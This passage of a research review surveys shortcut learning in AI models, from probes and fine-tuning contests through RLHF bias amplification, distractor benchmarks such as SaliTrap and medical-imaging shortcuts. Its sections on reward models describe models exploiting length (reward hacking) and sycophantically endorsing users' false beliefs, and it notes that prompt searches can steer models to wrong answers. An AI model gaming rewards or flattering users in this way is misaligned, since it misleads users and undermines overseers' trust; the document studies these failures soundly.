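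Fine-tuning is less predictable. A single random string hardly changes the average activity over a long passage, yet it can be a strong feature for a fine-tuned model. The researchers suspect that the model's attention mechanism, which lets it draw on particular words, picks out such strings, but could not confirm this. The strength rankings of the 37 features for probes and for fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.63.

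For a given method, the rankings were similar across models. The correlation with the rankings in four other models, including larger ones and ones from other developers, was 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. Availability therefore seems to depend partly on the text itself, or on what language models generally learn from text, and not only on the particular network.

Making the losing feature more conspicuous helped a little. The researchers rewrote passages so that, for instance, every sentence was a blatant lie. This moved fine-tuned models towards the losing feature by 3.7 on the log-odds scale, which reversed 58% of the near ties but not the clear defeats. It moved probes by only 0.22, which reversed one contest out of 663.

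Naming the wanted feature in the prompt worked better. For example, the researchers told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. When the training prompts included this kind of instruction, fine-tuned models relied more on the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those in which they had favoured a competing feature. Models relied less on some of the strongest features when these were named, perhaps because there was little room for an increase. In the 27-billion-weight model, naming worked even when the feature was lying.

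The instruction had almost no effect on probes, even though the model had read it before the passage. It changed the model's answer without changing how the model represented the text. A developer who can't remove a correlation from the training data therefore has a reason to fine-tune with an explicit instruction instead of training a probe.

Counterexamples also helped. In a further test, the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose. The classifier then handled the remaining combination (English code in this example) correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7, and most of these failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviour.

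A single score per feature does not explain some of the results. When one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hedged, sad ones, the fine-tuned model learned mood. When confident passages were sad and hedged ones were happy, it learned confidence instead, although both features were as predictive as before. When two features were nearly tied, the model gave the same answer to almost every passage in about 40% of training runs, using neither feature.

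An automated AI system did much of the work, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but they put the chance that their overall account is correct at around 80%. Their main concern is the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. They also matched passage lengths in the test data but not in the training data, though length does not seem to explain the results, since it predicted the winner only 53% of the time.

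The contests are also an extreme case, because real features rarely coincide in every example. They show which feature a model uses when both are equally reliable, but provide less evidence about what happens when one is slightly more reliable.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

A model can also rely on the grammatical pattern of a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied patterns defined by parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb, a name and another verb. In their opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense sentence with the same pattern.

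To test where this comes from, they built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts. The facts covered 17 kinds of relation, such as a place's country or a book's author, in four subject areas. Each relation had its own sentence pattern with deliberately neutral wording. For example, a sentence about a country might link two names only with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The model had to supply the second name.

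They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, and tested each on several versions of the sentences:

- The synonym version keeps the pattern and the meaning but changes the words.
- The antonym version keeps the pattern but reverses the meaning.
- The random version keeps the pattern but fills it with unrelated words.
- The paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the pattern.

Finally, they put names from one subject area into sentence patterns from another. For example, they asked about a country using a pattern that the model had seen only with genres. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned models gave the original answer.

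| Version of the sentence | 1B model, same area | 1B, other area | 13B model, same area | 13B, other area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

Reversing the meaning made almost no difference as long as the pattern and the subject area matched. Changing the subject area roughly halved the accuracy, even with the exact wording from training. The pattern mattered, so the model had not simply memorised which names go together. The larger model did much better on paraphrases in the same subject area, but no better when the pattern came from another area.

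Accuracy on the random version was only 13% to 24% within the same subject area, so the pattern alone was not enough. The striking example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical of how these models handled nonsense.

The neutral wording also made the pattern useful to the models. A sentence that mentions only an "association" could call for a country, an occupation or an author. Apart from the name itself, the form of the sentence was the best clue to the kind of answer needed, and it was always right in the training data, so relying on it there was not a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn such a link and keep following it even when it conflicts with the meaning of the words, but it does not show how often ordinary training data create one.

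Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. They used questions from a public collection of instructions that phrases each task in a fixed set of templates. The two tasks were judging the sentiment of a tweet and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They counted a template as familiar for a given question if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. The table shows accuracy after they replaced words in the template with synonyms.

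| Model | Sentiment, familiar template | Sentiment, unfamiliar | Inference, familiar template | Inference, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

These drops are weaker evidence than the results from the constructed dataset, because the method produces some of the gap. An "unfamiliar" template is defined as one the model had already failed with. The model may have failed because the wording was confusing, and synonyms would not necessarily fix that.

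The results for OLMo-2-7B also only partly fit the explanation that models rely on sentence patterns. A model that relies on the pattern should do well on familiar templates even when the words no longer make sense. On the sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% with synonyms to 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words, so it was using the words too. GPT-4o's results on the inference task fit better, since it scored 89% both with antonyms and with random words.

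Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because, of these models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on the two tasks. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They also report that links between sentence patterns and subject areas can make a model refuse harmful requests less reliably.

### How a slight preference becomes a large change

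After fine-tuning a language model on examples, developers often train it on human preferences using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

Because a reward model is also trained, it can favour an easy feature over a better one. In its study, Redwood Research also trained reward models on preferences in which the quality of an answer coincided with a feature of its style. These models tended to favour the same features as the models in the classification experiments.

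Reward models can learn from human ratings to score longer answers higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that people find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Length is also much easier to detect than accuracy or relevance, so it has high availability.

The second stage of training can then turn a slight preference into a very strong one. The language model is trained to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty strength, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers, which leaves

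new odds = starting odds × exp(reward difference / penalty strength).

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a long answer or a short one, and the two are equally good. The reward model scores the long one 0.5 higher, and the penalty strength is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the long answer by e⁵, or about 148, so the model now gives the long answer 99.3% of the time.

A reward difference of 0.5 comes from quite a mild preference, with raters choosing the long answer 62% of the time. This follows from the usual assumption in reward modeling that the log-odds of a rater preferring one answer equal the difference between the two rewards. The table shows how the share of long answers after training depends on the raters' preference and the penalty strength, again with equal odds before training.

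| Raters who prefer the long answer | Penalty strength 1 | Penalty strength 0.5 | Penalty strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 62% | 62% | 73% | 99% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the model reproduces the raters' proportions. With a strength of 0.1, it raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, which is a form of bias amplification. The reward model in this example matches the raters' preferences exactly, so all of the amplification comes from the second stage.

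The starting odds also matter. If only 1% of the model's answers were long before training, the same training would raise the share to 60%. If the model never gave long answers, the share would stay at zero. The formula describes the ideal solution, which real training only approximates because it usually stops earlier and the model may be unable to represent the solution exactly.

### Length in practice

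Wang and colleagues review earlier findings consistent with this account. Singhal and colleagues found that models gave steadily longer answers as training went on, adding repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Much of the apparent improvement from standard preference training came from the extra length. Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that if training against an imperfect reward model continues long enough, the model's reward score keeps rising while the actual quality of its answers stops improving and eventually falls.

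The effect can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons, and researchers later found that models trained this way can also exploit length. More recent models trained to reason may produce repetitive thoughts and pointless self-corrections, which some reward models score as if they were careful work.

One objection is that longer answers are sometimes better, since a recipe or a proof needs all its steps. If longer answers are better on average, a reward model that gives some weight to length is using real information, and some of the growth in length is an improvement.

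Whether this is harmful depends on how well the reward model can identify questions where length helps. Suppose the longer answer is better for 62% of questions. A reward model that identifies those questions can reward length only there. One that has learned only the average preference would lead to long answers almost every time, even though they would be worse for 38% of questions. That is still better than choosing at random. As with the Bayes-optimal classifier that had only one weak feature, amplification can be the best response to limited information, but it is a mistake when better information was available and the model did not use it.

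The objection is weaker when only the length changes, because length then cannot indicate better content. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zheng and colleagues of reward models that score each step in a chain of reasoning. These models gave higher scores to longer steps even when the logic was unchanged.

### Agreement with the user

Excessive agreement with users is easier to identify than excessive length, because researchers can choose questions with known answers. A model that accepts a user's wrong answer has made a factual mistake. A reward model may still learn to favour agreement, because users are often right and raters may like answers that support the user.

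Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training against a reward model makes a language model more sycophantic. They divide the possible answers to a question into those that accept the user's false belief and those that correct it. When a strong penalty keeps training from changing the model much, sycophancy rises if the answers that accept the belief have the higher average reward.

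If the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and have a reward of 1. The other half correct the user; nine in ten of these have a reward of 0 and one in ten has a reward of 5, so their average is 0.5. With a penalty strength of 10, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 51%. With a penalty strength of 1, the share falls to 15%, because training greatly increases the probability of the best corrections. Similarly, a reward model that favours corrections on average can still increase sycophancy if it gives a few agreeing answers extremely high scores.

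Measuring bias in the raters requires the same care. Shapira and colleagues prove that whether the reward model favours agreement depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, so it is not enough that they choose it more than half of the time. This average gives great weight to the most one-sided comparisons. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons, raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is absurd, and they prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

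Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 billion to 7 billion weights, on factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each question, the researchers had a language model generate 128 answers, instructing it to support the user in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. The reward models then scored the answers.

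For about 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave a higher average score to mistaken answers that agreed with the user than to corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. It was slightly higher when the user had challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

Some of this may have little to do with agreement. The instructions probably changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and a reward model might prefer an encouraging or confident tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or the strength of the sentiment. Reward models easily pick up on length, so the figure of 30% to 40% is an uncertain estimate of a preference for agreement itself.

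They then tested whether these scores predict what happens when a language model is optimised against the reward model. They used best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation. In the most extreme case, where half of the language model's answers agree with the user and every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the best of eight would agree with the user 99.6% of the time.

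As predicted, sycophancy increased with N on questions where the agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and decreased on the others. This is partly to be expected, since the same reward model sorted the questions and picked the answers. But the sorting was based on answers from different language models, so the test shows that a reward model's preference for agreement carries over from one model's answers to another's.

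Shapira and colleagues also compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This is closer to how developers train models in practice, but it is a single comparison and does not separate the reward model's effect from the rest of the training. They suggest penalizing agreement with false beliefs just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. This remedy belongs to a wider group of edits to reward models, and they have not tested it.

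They also suggest a way to trace the bias to its source. If raters favour agreement because they share the user's misconception, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Having someone else rate the answers should then make the reward model less sycophantic. This is still a conjecture, but developers could test it by collecting ratings from both the question's writer and someone else for the same questions.

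## Tests that add irrelevant details to a working model's input

Researchers can also test a finished model without training anything. They add an irrelevant detail, called a distractor, or change a detail that should not affect the correct answer, and count how often the model's answer changes. This measures the model's reliance on the detail directly, even for commercial models whose training data are secret, but it does not show where in training the reliance arose. Shaib and colleagues could trace errors to links between sentence patterns and subject areas only because they had built the training set themselves.

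Researchers measure the effect in two ways, as the change in overall accuracy and as the share of correct answers that become wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and adding irrelevant details makes 8 of those answers wrong but corrects 5 others. Accuracy falls by only 3 percentage points, although 10% of the answers that were correct are now wrong.

In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems, and language models made more mistakes. Later tests cover everyday tasks, long documents and images.

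### Numbers that hide an impossible task

A user wants to get a car washed, says that the car wash is 50 metres from home, and asks whether to walk or drive. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended walking because the distance is so short, which would leave the car at home. The researchers call this salience bias, in which a conspicuous detail, often a number, leads the model to compare or calculate and to overlook a condition that the user did not state.

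To measure it, they built SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions about tasks that cannot work as described. The questions contain six numbers on average. In one, the user wants to pay for groceries with game tokens from an amusement park and asks how much change to expect. In another, the user plans to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. A correct response points out the problem instead of doing the calculation.

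Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the others scored below 30%. The table shows results for six of the models. Its third column shows responses in which the model recognised the problem early but carried out the task anyway, which count as failures in SaliTrap.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Recognised it but complied | Total that recognised it early |
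|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 50.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 32.6% |

GLM-5.1 scored half as high as Claude Opus 4.7 but recognised the problem slightly more often. Whether its responses are failures depends on how people use them, because someone who reads the whole response will see the warning, while a program that extracts only the final number will discard it. The breakdown of failures is less reliable than the main score. Each response should get only one label, but the published rates for Claude Opus 4.7 imply a total of about 111%.

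Questions with more numbers had lower avoidance rates. This held for all four types of trap in SaliTrap, and the decline was steepest when a tool lacked a necessary property, like the funnel. Wu and colleagues show the trend in a graph but do not give the size of the effect per number. They do describe a simple model of it, in which

odds of avoiding the trap = exp(μ − λ₁ − λ₂ − …).

Here μ is the strength of the evidence that the task is impossible, and each λ is the pull of one number. If every λ were 0.2, six numbers would multiply the odds by e^(−1.2), or about 0.3, and an avoidance rate of 80% would fall to 55%. These values are invented, and the formula assumes that adding numbers can only lower the avoidance rate.

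The trend is a correlation across different questions, and those with more numbers may also be longer or describe less familiar tasks. A stronger test would compare the same question with and without its numbers.

The rates do not estimate everyday error, because Wu and colleagues chose questions that made a model fail. They tested candidates on a rotating group of four strong models, kept those that produced failures, and had a model rewrite the ones that were too easy to make the trap harder to see. They then retested each question five times and kept it only if the failure usually recurred. All four models are among the 12 in the results. SaliTrap also has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many people would miss the same problems when reading quickly.

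### Knowledge that the model has but does not use

A model might recommend the funnel because it lacks the information that sand would run out, or because it fails to use that information. To find out which, Wu and colleagues returned to responses in which four models had recognised the problem but complied. They replaced the original question with the impossible premise alone and asked the models whether it was realistic. The models rejected the premise in 90% to 97% of cases.

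This is weaker evidence than it seems because the model had already identified the problem in these responses. Besides removing the distracting numbers, the bare question also specifies exactly what to check.

A test of prompting provides better evidence because it includes the questions on which models had raised no objection. Wu and colleagues tested two models on SaliTrap, putting one of three short instructions before every question.

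| Instruction | GLM-5.1 avoided the trap | DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided the trap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check that the tools and conditions make the task possible | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| State first whether the task is feasible, then explain or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Beware of a hidden premise that cannot be true | 47.8% | 34.7% |

With the first instruction, the share of responses labelled as complete failures to object fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models therefore had much of the relevant knowledge. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro still failed more than half of the questions even with the best instruction.

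The test cannot show what problems the instructions would cause in ordinary use. Every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so the test does not penalize a model for objecting too often. A developer would also need to check how often the same instructions make a model object to feasible tasks.

### Misleading passages in long inputs

Distractors can also be whole passages. Many systems search for documents and give them to a language model with the user's question, and some of those documents are on topic but do not contain the answer. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured how the harm grows with the share of such passages.

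The researchers gave each model one passage containing the answer and filled the rest of the input with other passages in random order. Some of the filler was misleading, meaning a search engine had matched it to the question but it did not contain the answer. The rest was either a few repeated sentences about grass and sky or random Wikipedia passages. The researchers raised the misleading share of the filler from 0% to 100% while keeping the total length fixed. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions per setting, with lengths in tokens (words or parts of words).

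| Misleading share | 4,000 tokens, repeated sentences | 128,000 tokens, repeated sentences | 128,000 tokens, random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% |
| 1% | 89.0% | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 72.5% | 66.0% |
| 20% | 91.0% | 70.5% | 64.0% |
| 100% | 82.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |

In the long input with repeated sentences, the first tenth of the misleading text caused 58% of the total loss. It would have caused 10% if every passage did equal harm. The pattern appeared across several models and four sets of questions, though not in every setting. In the short input, the first tenth did no measurable harm.

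A tenth of a 128,000-token input is about 100 passages, compared with three or four for the short input, so the results do not show that a single misleading passage ruins a long input.

Gao and colleagues explain the pattern by the way attention works. A language model's attention heads are components that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. Each head gives every word a score, takes the exponential of the scores, and divides by their sum so that the shares add up to one. If a fraction p of the filler is misleading, the share of attention that goes to the correct passage is roughly

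1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb),

where a is the total pull of the filler if none of it is misleading, and b is its pull if all of it is.

In the heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses to retrieve information, misleading text scored on average 5.83 higher than the repeated sentences. Attention weights depend on the exponential of these scores, so each misleading token received about e^5.83, or 340, times as much attention as a token in the repeated sentences. When a tenth of the filler is misleading, that tenth receives about 97% of the attention given to filler.

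By this formula, attention to the correct passage should fall to about 3% of its original level once a tenth of the filler is misleading. Accuracy fell much less, from 87.0% to 72.5%, so the model can often answer correctly with very little attention on the right passage. The formula explains why the harm comes early but not how many answers will be wrong.

It also suggests that removing only some of the misleading passages will help little. Gao and colleagues tested this by starting with 80% misleading passages and gradually removing them. As the input shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved about as much as when they removed random passages from a different mixture. Most of the gain came from the shorter input. Removing misleading passages had a clear advantage only when almost none were left.

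### How irrelevant text reaches the answer

A distractor can do harm even if it doesn't resemble the question. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, while a sentence that states the answer raises it by 4.8. A drop of 2.3 makes "Berlin" ten times less likely relative to any word whose score has not changed.

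Kukreja and colleagues traced this effect through open models with up to about 8 billion weights. The irrelevant sentence did not damage what the models represented about Germany, since the information the researchers could measure at the word "Germany" was nearly unchanged. Some attention heads copied content from the irrelevant sentence to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

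They then looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the correct answer. These "intrusion heads" shifted part of their attention from the question to the sentence about computers. That sentence added support for words related to computers but had almost no direct effect on the score for "Berlin". That score fell mainly because the heads drew less from the question.

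To test whether these heads matter, the researchers blocked about ten of them, or 1% of all the heads in each model, from reading the irrelevant text at the point of prediction. Blocking removes the irrelevant text's contribution and also scales up the rest, because a head's shares of attention must still add up to one. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the irrelevant text, blocking multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7.

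They selected the heads using simple factual questions, then tested the same heads on four other tasks, including arithmetic problems and questions about medical abstracts. Blocking these heads recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, ranging from 49% to 63% across tasks. Blocking about twenty heads recovered only 31%, probably because some of the additional heads also read useful context.

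In another test, the researchers ran the same question without the distractor and copied the model's internal state at the end of that prompt into the distracted run. This recovered 98% of the loss on average, which shows that most of the harm passes through the end of the prompt and can be reversed there. It is not a practical remedy, since anyone who has the clean question could run that instead.

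These experiments intervene inside the model, so they are stronger evidence about the cause than comparing answers. But they cover only a few fairly small models that had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. In a larger model, different attention heads may be responsible, or the effect may be spread over too many heads to block.

### Irrelevant details in images and captions

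A reasoning model's written steps could help it dismiss an irrelevant detail or give it more opportunities to use one. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that answer questions about images.

The researchers built Distract-Bench from 506 questions about charts, diagrams, photographs and other images. An image generator added a true but irrelevant detail to each image, and human experts removed any examples in which the addition changed the correct answer. The researchers looked for details that might mislead, but they did not choose questions because a model had failed them, as was done for SaliTrap. The table shows accuracy for seven of the ten models.

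| Model | Original images | With distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| MMR1, a reasoning version of it | 83.4% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLThinker, another reasoning version | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, its reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% |

All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy with distractors than the models they were based on. When Sun and colleagues instead added noise, blur and similar damage to the same 506 images, the reasoning versions kept about as much of their accuracy as the base models did, so the problem was not a general weakness with altered images. Despite its larger loss, MMR1 remained slightly more accurate than its base model even with distractors. The differences can also be small in absolute terms. GPT-5's loss, for example, amounts to about 18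 questions.

GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53% of its wrong answers but only 9% of its correct ones. The distractor may have misled the model, or the model may mention more details of every kind when a question is hard. These percentages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Irrelevant text can also disrupt an answer based on an image. For *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that a model could answer from an image but not from its caption, such as what colour a flag is in a painting whose caption describes the mythological scene. They gave seven open models the image alone, then added the caption. With the caption added, the models got wrong between 3.4% and 13.6% of the questions they had answered correctly from the image alone.

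The caption did more harm than other text of the same length, so its content mattered as well as the extra length. The models that were best at reading the images were the least affected. The most accurate model answered 88% of the questions correctly from the image alone and got 3.4% of those wrong when the distractor was added, while the least accurate answered 46% correctly and then got 13.6% of those wrong. Across 70 combinations of model, image type and answer source, accuracy without the distractor and the rate of distraction had a correlation of −0.90.

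One explanation is that weaker models get their correct answers by smaller margins. A distractor that shifts the score by 1 will reverse a correct answer with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 4. The same irrelevant detail can therefore influence a decision more when the model extracts less from the relevant evidence.

The explanation also fits the reverse tests, which added an irrelevant image to a question about a text. On a harder set of questions, four of the seven models were clearly more distracted by images than by captions, and all four were worse at reading the texts than the images.

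### Unrelated prompts that steer answers

Besides lowering accuracy, irrelevant text can push a model towards a particular answer. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that steer a model without mentioning the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates about things such as personas, rituals or style, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The researchers tested the candidates, had the model write variations of the five best, and repeated this for three rounds.

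One goal was to make a model choose option A in multiple-choice questions. With the best prompts from the search, Qwen3.5-27B chose A for 99.7% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, compared with 92.2% after a direct command to always pick the first answer. On a set of simpler science questions, OLMo-3-7B chose A for 74% with the search prompts and 24% with the direct command.

Other goals were harder to achieve, such as making models answer arithmetic problems with a prime number. Qwen3.5-27B did so 66% of the time when told to directly but only 15% of the time with the prompts from the search.

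These prompts were unrelated to the subject of the questions but still hinted at the desired behaviour. To make models choose option A, the researchers had the generator write about being first, and to make them answer incorrectly, they had it write about misdirection. When they used mostly meaningless strings of characters instead, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A only 57% of the time.

The search could also raise accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% over seven sets of questions with the selected prompts, compared with 68% for a method that optimises prompts for each task and 60% for the best of several standard prompts. The three smaller models gained nothing over the best alternative. On GPQA, gibberish worked as well as readable prompts, and both kinds included an instruction about how to give the final answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from the answer format rather than the unrelated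 content.

The search tried up to about 100 prompts for each goal and kept the best, so the results show that such prompts exist, but they don't show that a typical irrelevant sentence has this much influence. The prompts also transferred poorly between tasks. OLMo-3-7B solved 90% of a set of arithmetic problems with a prompt selected for that set, but only 14% of the same problems with a prompt selected for medical questions.

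### Easy questions and everyday error

All these tests are designed to find weaknesses, so their results need to be weighed against how well models handle easy questions in general. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

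These figures are far above the 54.8% on SaliTrap, even though Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that had caused failures. Their filter was much weaker, because a question qualified if any of several models got it wrong once in four tries, whereas a failure on SaliTrap usually had to recur. The models in the results are also newer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two best on SaliTrap, were among the models used to select the questions for Humanity's First Exam, but 16 of the 18 models in its results came out after the selection ended.

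Four people tried the original version of each question, and their individual answers were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before this and later checks, the figure was 80.3%. The best models are therefore at least comparable to a single person on these questions, although the models also answered variants that people did not try.

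Reliability was lower than single-try accuracy. Each question belongs to a group of four that test the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or layout. On average, the five best models answered all four versions correctly on all four tries in only 85.8% of groups. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception.

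Humanity's First Exam does not isolate the effect of distractors, because it does not include matched versions of questions with and without them. It also has few questions like the one about the car wash, since only 16 cover common sense and basic physics. Its results show that the best models of late 2026 rarely fail easy questions, but they do not show how often a conspicuous number in an ordinary request would mislead those models.

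## Observations of image, medical and scientific models

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted a feature, altered an input or wrote questions to expose a weakness. Models also learn shortcuts from data collected for practical purposes. These cases show that the problem also arises outside experiments, though they seldom isolate its cause as well as an experiment can.

### Image labelling

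*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of a model that amplified a gender imbalance in photographs from the web. The model names the activity in a picture and who or what fills each role in it. In the training pictures of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men and the rest were women. On new pictures from the same collection, the model labeled only 16% of the cooks as men.

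The researchers found this bias amplification by counting the model's predictions for 212 activities. The skew towards one gender grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities whose training data were at least 70% one gender. In a second model, which labelled 66 kinds of object, the average increase was 3.6 points. The skew grew for 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects.

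Guessing could produce a change as large as the one for cooking. Suppose a model can detect the cook's gender in half of the pictures and labels the rest "woman" because most cooks in the training data are women. It will then label about 16% of the pictures "man".

However, the 16% refers to the pictures that the model labelled as cooking, which may not be the ones that show cooking. The model named the activity and a given role correctly only 24% of the time, so it may have mistaken other pictures of women for cooking. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on pictures from the same source, so the skew grew without any intended distribution shift.

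### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined how the models did this, using explanation methods, some of which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction. The models relied on cues such as text markers and the patient's position, and failed when tested at new hospitals.

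Developers often took training X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason a review found few clinically usable models a year into the pandemic.

Better data collection can avoid some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that test whether a single property, such as sharpness, separates positive X-rays from negative ones. Sharpness and contrast each separated the two groups in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

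DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result on outside data does not rule out a shortcut. Suppose two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed and the others standing up. A model that relies on the patient's position will do well at both, and its developers may conclude that it has learned to recognise the disease.

### Knees, beer and refried beans

Hill and colleagues (2024) made the shortcut obvious by training networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where chance is 0.5. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), an article on the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy for beans as moderate and the accompanying explanation maps as spurious.

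These scores are far from perfect, but they would look promising for a more plausible target. If the target had been future knee pain, readers might have taken an AUC of 0.73 as evidence that the networks had found an early sign of disease in the bone. Readers don't expect a knee to reveal bean consumption, so they look for another explanation.

Differences between clinics could be enough for a network to predict from X-rays, better than chance, whether patients avoid beer. Suppose two clinics X-ray equal numbers of patients, and 30% of the patients at one clinic avoid beer but 60% at the other do. A network that identifies only which clinic took the X-ray would predict beer avoidance with an AUC of 0.65. An X-ray can also contain clues to a patient's sex or weight, which may be related to diet.

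The cues do predict diet in these data, so the predictions have some basis, but they don't show that diet leaves a visible mark on the knee. An absurd target also gives developers a rough idea of how well a network can do with indirect cues alone, though those cues may predict the disease they want to detect better or worse than they predict the absurd target.

### Scanner fingerprints

Medical scanners can leave traces that a network can detect more easily than the disease. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves the tissue gives off. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) analysed calf images from two scanners of the same model. About half of the 295 people scanned had peripheral artery disease.

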